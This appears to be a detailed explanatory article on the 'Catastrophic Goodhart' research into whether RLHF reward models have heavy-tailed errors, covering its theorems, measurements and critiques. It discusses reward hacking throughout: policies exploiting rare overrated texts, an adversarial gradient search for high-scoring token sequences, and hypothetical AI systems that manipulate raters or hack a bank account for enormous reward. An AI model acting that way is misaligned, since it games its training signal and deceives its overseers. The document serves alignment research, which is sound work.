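# Drake Thomas, Thomas Kwa and Adrià Garriga-Alonso on whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors

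## What a heavy-tailed reward error is and why it would matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people judge to be good. Training involves far more text than people could read, so developers collect a sample of human judgements and fit a reward model to it. The reward model takes a text and returns a number meant to predict how good people would find that text. The language model then learns to produce texts with high numbers. Some of the numbers are wrong, so the language model may learn to produce texts that the reward model overrates. To limit this, developers usually penalize the language model for moving far from the model that training started with.

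Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this safeguard can fail completely. Whether it can fail depends on the tail of the reward model's errors, meaning how often the model makes extreme overestimates.

### The objective and its penalty

The language model before RLHF is the base policy, π₀. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one.) Training looks for a new policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

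E[U(π)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here E[U(π)] is the average score that the reward model gives to texts from π. The second term is the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x, and the divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when P and Q agree, and it becomes large when P often produces outcomes that Q almost never produces. The number β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target.

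Developers penalize divergence from the base policy because a reward model should be most accurate on texts like the ones they fitted it to, and those resemble the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues cite supporting experiments in which output quality began to fall during further training once the divergence grew too large, a decline known as overoptimization.

To reason about the mistakes, the authors split the score in two:

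U = V + X

U is the proxy reward, the score the reward model gives. V is the true utility, the value that the developers actually want. X is the error, defined as U − V. A text can get a high U because it is good (high V) or because the reward model overrates it (high X), and training uses only the sum of V and X. Because X is defined as a difference, assumptions enter only with claims about how X is distributed or how it relates to V.

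### Heavy and light tails

Suppose the base policy writes a great many texts, and someone could record the error X on each. Let F̄(x) be the share of texts whose error is above x. The distribution of X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A reward model's error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than any exponential as the overestimate gets larger. It is light-tailed if the probability falls at least as fast as some exponential. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed. Only the upper end of the distribution matters here, so sometimes giving good texts scores that are far too low does not make a reward model's error heavy-tailed.

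If two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to something very large, probably one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary. If they were normally distributed with equal spread, both would probably be fairly large.

No reward model for text can have an error that is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. A model with a limited context window accepts only a finite number of texts, so their scores have a maximum, and the distribution has no tail beyond it. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a distribution as heavy-tailed in effect if a heavy-tailed law describes it well over the range it covers and its values get large enough, though they do not specify how large. The size of the values matters because scores that follow a power law but have a modest maximum allow little of the failure described in the theorems.

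### What extreme scores cost under the penalty

An example with numbers makes the mechanism easier to see. Take an error with the power-law tail Pr(X > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1. Under the base policy, an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion texts. Now change the policy so that such texts make up 1% of its output, and leave the relative frequencies otherwise as they were. If q is the old probability of the rare group and p the new one, the divergence is

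p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p = 0.01 and q = 10⁻⁹, this comes to about 0.15 nats. Errors above 1,000 average 1,500 under this distribution, so the change adds about 15 to the mean error, and also to the mean score if V stays the same. The table compares this change with a more extreme version of it, and with two attempts at it when the error follows a standard normal distribution.

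| Error distribution | New weight | On errors above | KL cost (nats) | Added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, x⁻³ | 1% | 1,000 | 0.15 | 15 |
| Power law, x⁻³ | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 150 |
| Standard normal | 1% | 10 | 0.48 | 0.1 |
| Standard normal | 0.01% | 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Under the power law, a policy that aims at rarer and more extreme errors departs less from the base policy and raises the mean score more. The second policy behaves like the base policy 9,999 times out of 10,000, yet it raises the mean ten times as much as the first. The sequence of policies can continue as long as higher scores exist. If the highest possible score were 10,000, the first policy would still be possible, almost unchanged, but the second would not.

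Under the normal distribution, the same strategy raises the mean much less than shifting the whole distribution upwards a little. With a divergence of 0.48 nats, such a shift raises the mean by almost 1, and no policy with that divergence can raise it more.

Moving a small probability p onto errors above x adds roughly p · log(1/F̄(x)) to the KL divergence and at least about p · x to the expected reward, so each extra unit of reward requires roughly log(1/F̄(x)) / x of KL divergence. As x grows, this ratio rises for a normal distribution, approaches a constant for an exponential tail, and falls to zero for a heavy tail. Falling to zero is equivalent to the definition of a heavy tail.

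### What the theorems prove

Theorem 1 generalizes the power-law example. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε, no matter how large M is or how small ε > 0 is.

Theorem 2 covers the case where the original distribution is light-tailed. A cap on the divergence then also caps the mean, and the mean approaches its original value as the divergence shrinks to zero.

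Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. It assumes that adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, both of which are true in RLHF. If the scores of the base policy's texts are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a divergence from the base policy below ε. The policy in the proof writes almost exactly as the base policy does, but very occasionally produces a text with an enormous score.

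To reach a conclusion about true utility, V, the authors also assume that V is light-tailed and apply Theorem 2 to it. As the divergence goes to zero, average utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's, while the proxy reward can grow without limit. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. "Catastrophic" echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a model losing one skill as it learns another. Here it means that optimization has achieved nothing, and does not imply a disaster in the world. If V is also heavy-tailed, we can infer almost nothing from a small divergence about average utility, which could end up very high or very low.

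Theorem 3 shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find one, which the authors treat as a separate question.

Theorem 4 is the favourable result. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the average true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The policy also favours texts with larger errors, but this does not stop the utility from rising. The policy multiplies the probability of each text by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). Because X and V are independent, the factor for X has no effect on the distribution of V, so V rises as it would if the policy were optimized for V directly.

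The formal statement of Theorem 4 doesn't list independence as a condition, but Kwa and colleagues include it when they introduce the theorem and when they discuss limitations. The theorem also requires a slightly stronger condition than light tails as defined above. With an exactly exponential tail, the objective has no maximum once β is small enough, so there is no optimal policy. Tails that fall faster than every exponential, like the normal distribution's, avoid this problem.

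Theorems 1 to 3 do not assume that error and utility are independent, so the bad outcome is possible whatever the relation between them. The guarantee of a good outcome holds only if they are independent, which the authors doubt is true in practice.

### From a forum post to a conference paper

The work began with a simpler model of optimization. On 9 May 2023, Thomas published *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023), written with Kwa, on LessWrong, an online forum where much discussion of AI alignment takes place. Thomas had at first understood Goodhart's law to mean that optimizing an imperfect proxy hard enough always fails. A later mathematical objection was that if the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, selecting for a higher proxy always brings more of the goal, only less efficiently than selecting for the goal itself. Thomas and Kwa replied that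 this result depends on the normal distribution's unusually thin tails.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models optimization as keeping only outcomes whose proxy score is above a threshold, then raising the threshold. Thomas and Kwa assumed that X and V were independent. They found that if X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, average utility rises at first, but falls back to its level without selection as the threshold keeps rising. If the tail of X is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, average utility grows without limit. They called both the threshold model and the independence assumption "really strong", and said that real life violates both.

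A year later, Kwa's *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024) replaced the threshold with the KL penalty that RLHF uses and removed the independence assumption from the negative result. The joint paper with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, of the research organisation FAR AI, followed in July. It keeps the threshold results as Theorems 5 and 6 and adds experiments. Kwa and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, on 11 December 2024.

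The paper lists Drake Thomas at Anthropic, the AI company, but notes that the work was done while Thomas was not there. Thomas was on Anthropic's pretraining team as of October 2024, and before that did independent alignment research and worked in quantitative finance. Kwa, listed as independent and at FAR Labs, later joined the AI evaluation organisation METR and then OpenAI.

The theorems don't establish which kind of error real reward models have. Nobody can measure X directly for a given text, because that would require knowing the text's true utility V. The scores U are easy to collect, though, so the authors tried to learn what they could from the scores of two open-source reward models.

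## How the authors measured two reward models and what they found

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models in 2024. The smaller one comes from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and builds on Pythia 1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, was developed at Berkeley and has about 7 billion parameters. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher.

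The authors collected scores for large samples of text and looked at how the scores were distributed. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores, because samples include few texts from the far end of a tail. For example, a kind of text that occurs once in a million will probably not appear in a sample of 30,000.

### The samples

One sample consisted of 30,000 gibberish sequences, each made of 1,024 tokens picked uniformly at random. For the other sample, Meta's Llama 2 7B-chat generated 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting with five random tokens. The model sampled at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities for each token unchanged.

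Both reward models scored the random sequences, and only Starling scored the Llama-written ones. In the main text, Kwa and colleagues say that Pythia 1.4B and Llama 7B-chat scored the random sequences, but in the figure captions they name the Pythia reward model and Starling. The captions are almost certainly right, since Llama 7B-chat writes text and does not give scores, and they also discuss "Starling on random inputs" in their results. The discrepancy remains in the version published in the NeurIPS proceedings.

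### How to read the plots

The authors used four kinds of plot, including histograms. A histogram shows how many scores fall into each interval, which makes the overall shape and any skew visible. It shows the tail poorly, because the highest few dozen of the 30,000 scores form bars too short to see.

A normal probability plot compares a sample with a normal distribution. To make one, you sort the data and plot each value against the typical value at the same rank in a normal sample, as *Normal Probability Plot* explains in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. Data from a normal distribution lie close to a straight line. If the upper tail is heavier than normal, the highest points lie above the line. This pattern alone doesn't show that the tail is heavy, because exponential data also produce it and are not heavy-tailed.

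An exponential probability plot works the same way, with the exponential distribution in place of the normal, and it comes closer to the question. Kwa and colleagues drew it for the upper half of the scores. If a share F̄(x) of texts score above x, the point for x has height x and a horizontal position of log(1/F̄(x)), apart from a constant. Because that logarithm also sets the KL cost of aiming at scores above x, the plot shows how much score a policy can reach at each level of cost:

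- With an exponential tail, the points form a straight line.
- With a lighter tail, the curve bends downwards.
- With a heavy tail, the slope keeps growing without limit.

The Hill plot is the hardest to read. It uses the Hill estimator, a statistic for power-law tails, in which Pr(X > x) is proportional to x^(−α). To calculate it, take the k highest scores, divide each by the next score below the group, and average the logarithms of the results:

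H(k) = (1/k) · Σ log(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎), for i from 1 to k

Here X₍₁₎ is the highest score, X₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. If the scores follow a power law, these logarithms average 1/α wherever the cutoff is, so a plot of H(k) against k should be flat at 1/α, apart from random error.

Plots of real data are rarely so clear. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, advised reading the value from a stable region of the plot, but found that the plot works well only when the distribution is very close to a pure power law. For one simulated sample with a heavy tail, they wrote that a reader "would have to be paranormal" to find the true value with confidence.

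*Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) points out that the Hill estimator gives a positive number for any distribution, even a light-tailed one, so a positive value is not evidence of a power law. In *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values* (2017), the Hill plot for 500 values from an exponential distribution generally rises instead of levelling off. *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) explicitly warns against using Hill plots to establish that data are heavy-tailed.

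The table shows the values that the estimator approaches in large samples from three known distributions.

| Scores used | Standard normal | Exponential | Power law, exponent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Top 1% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Top 10% | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Only the power law gives the same value at every cut. The values for the normal and exponential distributions both rise past 0.20 as the cut changes, so a value of 0.20 at one cut is not enough to distinguish them from a power law with exponent 5.

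### What the scores looked like

| Reward model | Texts | Normal plot | Exponential plot | Hill plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Approximately normal | Not shown | Not shown |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Random tokens | Heavier-tailed than normal | Fits light or heavy tails, with an outlier | About 0.20 in one part, fluctuating in another |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Written by Llama | Approximately normal | Bends downwards | Does not stabilize |

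Two of the three results are straightforward. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens look normal, and a normal tail is much lighter than an exponential one. Starling's scores on Llama's text also look roughly normal. Their histogram is skewed to the left, so the longer tail consists of low scores and doesn't indicate extreme overestimates.

A Hill plot should stabilize if the distribution is a power law. Kwa and colleagues' caption for the Llama text extends this to all heavy-tailed distributions, but the lognormal is heavy-tailed, has a true Hill value of zero, and need not produce a stable plot. The exponential plot is better evidence here. A lognormal tail eventually bends upwards on that plot, whereas Starling's curve bends downwards as far as the sample reaches.

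### The ambiguous case

The authors call the result for Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous. The histogram has a single peak and a slight skew to the right. The normal plot shows a tail heavier than normal, and the exponential plot has an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

One outlier is weak evidence of a heavy tail, because the highest value varies a lot from sample to sample. Even with an exponential distribution, about one sample in 20 has a highest value that exceeds the second highest by more than three times the distribution's mean. A heavy tail would show more clearly as a steady upward bend over many points.

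The Hill estimate is harder to interpret. According to the caption, it appears to be 0.20 "for higher values but fluctuates for lower values". If "values" means values of k, the estimate fluctuates where it uses the fewest scores. Random error is largest there, but those scores are also furthest into the tail.

A stable value of 0.20 would mean a power law with exponent 5. A score ten times as high would be 100,000 times as rare, but the tail would still be heavy.

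However, the estimator gives about 0.13 for the top 1% of a normal sample and 0.18 for the top 1% of an exponential one. The top 1% of 30,000 scores contains 300, so an estimate near 0.20 has a random error of only about 0.01. The main difficulty is that the estimator gives similar values for quite different tails, and a larger sample would not remove it.

The choice of zero also affects the Hill estimate, which depends on ratios between scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing in RLHF, because every policy's average reward rises by the same amount. But subtracting one standard deviation from every value in the normal sample raises the Hill estimate at the top 1% from 0.13 to about 0.21, and adding one lowers it to about 0.09, even though the tail is equally light in all three cases.

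Adding or subtracting a constant from every value can bias the estimated exponent, even when the tail is a power law. Rácz, Kertész and Eisler (2009) showed this in *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator* by shifting samples of 10,000 values drawn from a power law with exponent 2.36. The bias appeared even though an automatic method chose how much of the tail to use. They proposed estimating the shift together with the exponent, and warned that estimating large exponents requires very large samples. Kwa and colleagues describe no correction for shifts.

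The authors correctly conclude that the Hill estimate is consistent with a light tail. But it is also consistent with a power law, and neither probability plot shows which of the two is right.

The authors give more weight to the text that Llama 7B-chat wrote, where the evidence for a light tail is clearer. Their theorems concern the scores of texts from the base policy, so the same reward model can be light-tailed with one base policy and heavy-tailed with another. Developers start RLHF from a working language model, and Llama 7B-chat is a much more realistic starting point than a policy that picks tokens uniformly at random. The authors therefore believe that Starling is more likely to be light-tailed in the sense that matters for their results.

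This is a good reason to prefer the Llama sample, but it does not explain why the two samples look different. The random sequences were also about eight times as long, and the authors did not vary length and randomness separately.

### Searching for high scores

If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 16,000 is typically about four standard deviations above the mean. A sample of that size cannot show whether a few very rare texts have enormous scores. The authors therefore looked for such texts directly, using Starling.

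They adapted a method from research on adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model misbehave. They first considered Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had used to get past the safety training of chat models, but chose Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster variant from the company Haize Labs. The search starts with a sequence of tokens and uses Starling's gradients to estimate which replacements would raise its score. It tries some of these, keeps the ones that raise the score, and repeats. The search ran for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens and took about eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, compared with about five for the sampling plots.

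The best sequence scored 2.2377. Its log-probability under Llama 2 7B-chat was −1339.70, or about −10 per token. On average, Llama would choose each next token about once in 24,000 times. Llama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the sequence is nearly as improbable as a string of random tokens.

To judge whether this score matters, Kwa and colleagues imagined a policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise writes as Llama does. Let α be the 1% and q the sequence's probability under Llama. Because α is small but far larger than q, the divergence is approximately

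α · log(α/q) = 0.01 × (1339.70 − 4.61) = 13.35 nats

The gain in average score is 1% of the difference between the sequence's score and Llama's average of −0.3329:

0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257

The paper has a sign error in each calculation, but neither affects the conclusion. The authors print the divergence as α(log(α) − 1339.70), which would be about −13.44, although a KL divergence cannot be negative. They print the gain as α × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which would be 0.019. The results they state, 13.35 and 0.02571, are correct if the log-probability has the opposite sign and Llama's average score is −0.3329.

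A gain of 0.026 is very small for that much divergence. A policy could instead sample texts from Llama and keep only those with the highest scores. Keeping a share p of the texts gives a divergence of log(1/p) nats, so at 13.35 nats the policy would keep about 1.6 texts in a million. If the scores were normally distributed, all of these would be more than about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. The search's gain of 0.026 would match that only if the standard deviation of the scores were about 0.005.

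The failure described in the theorems would require a far higher score. A policy that diverges from Llama by 0.01 nats could use a sequence this improbable only about 7.5 times in a million. To raise the average score by 1, the sequence would have to score about 130,000 above Llama's average. The best sequence the search found scored 2.57 above it.

The calculation covers only one sequence, however. A policy could instead spread the same 1% over every text that scores at least 2.2377. Together, those texts are more probable under Llama than the one sequence, so the divergence would be lower than 13.35 nats, possibly much lower. The low score is more informative than the divergence, because a search aimed directly at high scores found nothing extreme.

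Kwa had previewed the measurements in the LessWrong post of 15 May 2024. There Kwa described reward models of about 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, with maximum scores below 100, and concluded that current open-source reward models probably do not have heavy-tailed error. The larger size matches Starling, but the smaller does not match the 1.4 billion in the paper. Kwa may have been describing a different small model or giving the wrong size, and the paper does not explain the difference. The limit of 100 is also hard to interpret without the spread of the scores, since a score of 100 would be ordinary for some reward models and extreme for others.

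## Whether light-tailed scores show light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues write that light-tailed scores are "a strong indication" of light-tailed error. To conclude from their measurements that RLHF can cope with reward errors, a reader would have to accept three claims:

- The samples and the search reached the part of the tail that matters.
- If the scores U are light-tailed, the errors X are too.
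- If the errors are light-tailed, optimizing the scores also raises true utility V.

The tests covered only a small part of the tail. Inferring light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores is reasonable, but it depends on a condition on V. Light-tailed errors alone do not make optimization safe.

### How much of the tail the tests covered

A sample of n texts covers the tail of the scores only to a depth of about log n nats, which is the divergence of a policy that keeps the best-scoring 1/n of texts. That depth is 10.3 nats for the 30,000 random sequences and 9.7 nats for the 16,000 texts written by Llama.

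The failure in Theorem 3 can come from much rarer texts, like the one-in-a-billion texts in the earlier power-law example. A sample of 16,000 would almost certainly contain none of them.

Thomas, Kwa and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their search for high scores does not rule out a tail heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart, since nobody can check all of the "more than 10^2000" possible sequences. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^600 sequences of 133 tokens, the length they searched, and about 10^4,600 of 1,024 tokens. Because the search moved in small steps, it could easily miss a text with an enormous score if similar texts had ordinary scores.

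The prompts also differed from those in RLHF, because each Llama text began with five random tokens rather than a user's request. If a reward model had heavy-tailed scores on one prompt in a thousand, its scores over all prompts would be heavy-tailed too, and a policy could exploit those prompts while behaving normally on the rest.

Tails seem to differ between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated a tail index for each of 500 prompts from 1,024 answers per prompt, and the estimates varied widely. However, they rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and call a tail heavy if many answers score close to the maximum. The theorems require almost the opposite, a few answers with enormous scores. Their result is a reason to measure prompts separately, but not evidence of catastrophic Goodhart.

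A standard way to estimate tail shape is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold, then raise the threshold and check that the estimated shape parameter stays stable. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did neither. The shape parameter is positive for a power law, zero for tails like the exponential or normal, and negative if the scores have an upper limit. Unlike the Hill estimate, this estimate does not change when a constant is added to every score, so it would have helped with the ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. It would not have settled the matter, because the shape parameter of a lognormal distribution is also zero.

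### Newer reward models

Both models in the 2024 tests were small, and developers have since released better ones. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, examined Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They had a small Llama model complete each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem 5,000 times, then scored the completions. The distributions were irregular overall, but the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999. Nine more partial answers to randomly chosen problems from the same competition gave similar results.

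This is the most direct support for light tails in a newer model, but it covers only mathematics. Its 5,000 completions reach a depth of 8.5 nats, slightly less than the 2024 samples did.

The same reward model can produce heavier-tailed scores when a policy is trained to exploit it. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe common open-source reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a language model, with a KL penalty, to exploit Skywork-Reward-V2 through unusual sequences of tokens, and the scores of its outputs had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As training moved the policy further from its starting point, its Skywork score kept rising, while its score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

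A distribution can have a heavier tail than a normal distribution without being heavy-tailed, and these scores came from a policy trained to seek high scores, not from the base policy. The experiment does show that a reward model can be easy to exploit even if its scores on ordinary answers look normally distributed, because a trained attacker can find weaknesses that a sample of ordinary answers misses.

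None of these studies measured the tail of a reward model with more than 8 billion parameters.

### From scores to errors

A short argument shows when the tail of U is a good guide to the tail of X. Since X = U − V, an error above x requires either a score above x/2 or a utility below −x/2. Therefore

Pr(X > x) ≤ Pr(U > x/2) + Pr(V < −x/2)

If scores have a light upper tail and utility V has a light lower tail, then the error also has a light upper tail. Light-tailed scores can therefore occur with heavy-tailed overestimates only if V has a heavy lower tail. The most overrated texts would then need a utility low enough to cancel most of the overestimate.

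Kwa and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, but they call it unusual and do not expect it in practice. It is not far-fetched, however. A text that helped someone cause a disaster could be vastly worse than an ordinary bad answer, yet a reward model might give both similarly low scores. The error on the dangerous text would then be enormous, and the distribution of scores would not show it.

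This gap matters less than it seems for catastrophic Goodhart. Training favours high scores, and the dangerous text in this example has a low score. If U is light-tailed, Theorem 2 limits the average score a policy can reach at a given divergence, whatever the tail of X. Light-tailed scores therefore rule out policies with unlimited proxy reward and almost no divergence. The tail of X matters for Theorem 4, the favourable result.

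The size of an error also depends on the scale of the scores. Zhang and colleagues raised the absolute values of scores to powers of 6, 8 and 10 and kept their signs. This turns a normal distribution into a heavy-tailed one but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so it would not affect a result on RewardBench. A good result on RewardBench is therefore no evidence about a reward model's tail. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on the transformed scores with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model, used only for evaluation, rose at first and then collapsed.

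### The puzzle of overoptimization

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied overoptimization using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its scores and optimized against those. Beyond a certain point, the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell.

This conflicts with the reassuring reading of the 2024 measurements, because under Theorem 4 light-tailed, independent errors should let utility keep rising.

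Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are dependent. A policy optimized for high error may produce features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike, so the most overrated texts also tend to be bad. Alternatively, they say, a better search might find heavy-tailed scores in open-source reward models, or OpenAI's models might have heavy-tailed errors while the open-source ones do not.

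Real scores have a maximum, which is a further reason to prefer dependence. The maximum means that an optimal policy exists for every positive β. If X and V were independent, the reasoning behind Theorem 4 would apply, and average utility would rise as β fell, however heavy the tail looked below the maximum. Heavy-tailed independent errors could still cause a decline if training missed the optimal policy, or in best-of-N, which means drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. But Gao and colleagues saw declines with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, and dependence can account for both.

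### A counterexample with normal errors

Kwa and colleagues give an example showing that the independence assumption cannot be weakened to require only that errors average zero and are light-tailed at every level of utility. Let utility V follow a standard normal distribution. Let the error X be normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is then exactly right about very good and very bad texts, and unbiased but noisy about ordinary ones.

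Suppose we keep only texts whose score U is at least t. When t is large, a text can pass either because it is truly that good or because it is ordinary but has a large error. The error has twice the standard deviation of V, so at high thresholds almost every text that passes is ordinary with a large error.

By direct calculation, average utility tends to 1 as t grows, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. Among the noisy texts, those with higher V need a smaller error to pass. At t = 10, a text with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10, while a text with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9, which is about 12 times as probable. This advantage grows with t, so the texts that pass concentrate just below V = 1, the top of the noisy range. Average utility under the optimal KL-penalized policy also tends to 1 as β goes to zero.

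The table compares the example with a case in which X always has variance 4 and is independent of V.

| Threshold t | Share of texts kept in the example | Average V in the example | Average V with independent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1 in 2.3 million | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| 20 | 6 in 10²³ | 0.77 | 4.05 |

The correction does not affect the authors' main point. With independent errors, average utility grows without limit, whereas in the example it never rises much. The example also shows ordinary overoptimization before it reaches its limiting behavior. As selection becomes stricter, average utility rises to about 0.74, then falls to about 0.3. It recovers only under selection far stricter than anyone could carry out by sampling.

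A limit of 1 is not strictly catastrophic Goodhart, because it is above the base policy's average of 0. If the noisy texts are instead those with V between −2 and −1, the average tends to −1. Optimization then makes the policy worse than the base policy, even though the errors are still light-tailed and still average zero at every level of utility.

### What kind of dependence does harm

In the forum discussion of Thomas and Kwa's 2023 post, a reviewer argued that independent errors are implausible in the cases people worry about. People choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones the connection may vanish or reverse. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, for example, but not in a world full of artificial faces. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one written with superhuman skill at manipulation.

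Thomas had discussed the same assumption with another commenter and expected similar results to hold under much weaker assumptions. The counterexample shows that a weaker assumption must be chosen carefully.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, seem at first to contradict the counterexample. They conclude that when the goal and the error are both light-tailed, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. Their proof covers a narrower case, in which the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then for a large threshold m the average goal is approximately

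m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The counterexample meets neither condition. Its error has a variance of about 2.7, compared with 1 for utility, and error and utility are not jointly normal. Because they are uncorrelated, they would be independent if they were jointly normal, but the error does depend on utility, which affects only its spread.

The condition that the goal has the larger variance also matters, because it ensures that a + c is always positive and so the goal rises with the threshold. Without it, the goal can fall. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra unit of proxy reward lowers the average goal by about 0.25 units, even though the goal and the error are both normal. This happens because worse texts tend to be more overrated, and the errors are large enough to outweigh differences in the goal.

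Majka and El-Mhamdi also study a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Optimizing the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the error's power-law tail is lighter, so a lighter tail is not always safer, even among heavy-tailed errors.

### Evidence from answers that can be checked

Mathematics and programming problems let researchers examine errors more directly, because anyone can check whether an answer is right. If V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V has no tail, so the tails of U and X must be equally heavy.

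In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance.

With normally distributed scores, this pattern is enough to make best-of-N fail. For small N, the higher average of the correct answers decides the outcome. For large N, the highest score usually belongs to the group with the larger spread. If correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

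N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The crossover comes at about 7 answers if the means differ by 1, and at about 3,000 if they differ by 2. With more answers than that, accuracy eventually falls below that of a single random answer and towards zero.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses the contrasting case, in which normal errors have the same standard deviation σ for right and wrong answers. Best-of-N then approaches perfect accuracy, with a shortfall that shrinks roughly as exp(−√(2 log N)/σ). Accuracy improves slowly, since doubling the exponent means raising N to the fourth power. Both cases have normal tails, so a test for heavy tails could not distinguish them.

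In the real data, Yano and colleagues found that best-of-N often improved slowly or levelled off as N grew, and in some settings its accuracy declined. Declines were particularly common with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, one of the 8-billion-parameter models. The experiments did not use RLHF, which can produce texts that would not appear in 10,000 samples from a fixed model.

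## How far the authors think the worry applies to RLHF

Thomas, Kwa and Garriga-Alonso think catastrophic Goodhart could happen in RLHF with future rewards, but they do not claim that it happens today. They also think the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### What each of them has said

In his May 2024 forum post, Kwa judged that open-source reward models probably did not have heavy-tailed error. He and his colleagues were more cautious in the joint paper, where they called their measurements consistent with light-tailed error and noted that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not guarantee them. Kwa also wrote in the post that heavy-tailed reward was "much more likely" in open-ended environments, especially where reward depends on real-world outcomes. In the paper, the three wrote only that future rewards could have heavy-tailed error,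 because heavy tails are so common elsewhere.

Kwa's post gives several examples. Financial returns, wealth and income are heavy-tailed. Agents trained in simulations have exploited faults in the physics to reach values thousands of times higher than normal. If a person or another model rates answers on a scale with no upper limit, an AI system might manipulate the rater into giving an enormous score. An agent trained to maximize its expected wealth might do best by pursuing a tiny chance of hacking its bank account, or of causing hyperinflation, to reach a balance above $10^100.

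Not all of these examples show heavy-tailed error. A trading firm wants profit, so heavy-tailed returns make its true utility V heavy-tailed, and the theorems then imply almost nothing about V. The hacked bank account is a better example, because the balance rises without making anyone better off.

Theorem 4 requires errors to be independent of utility. The authors doubt that they are, so they conclude that something besides the KL penalty must help explain RLHF's current success. The penalty can still limit damage. If utility V is standard normal, Theorem 2 applied to losses implies that a policy within d nats of the base policy has an average utility at most √(2d) lower, whatever the errors are.

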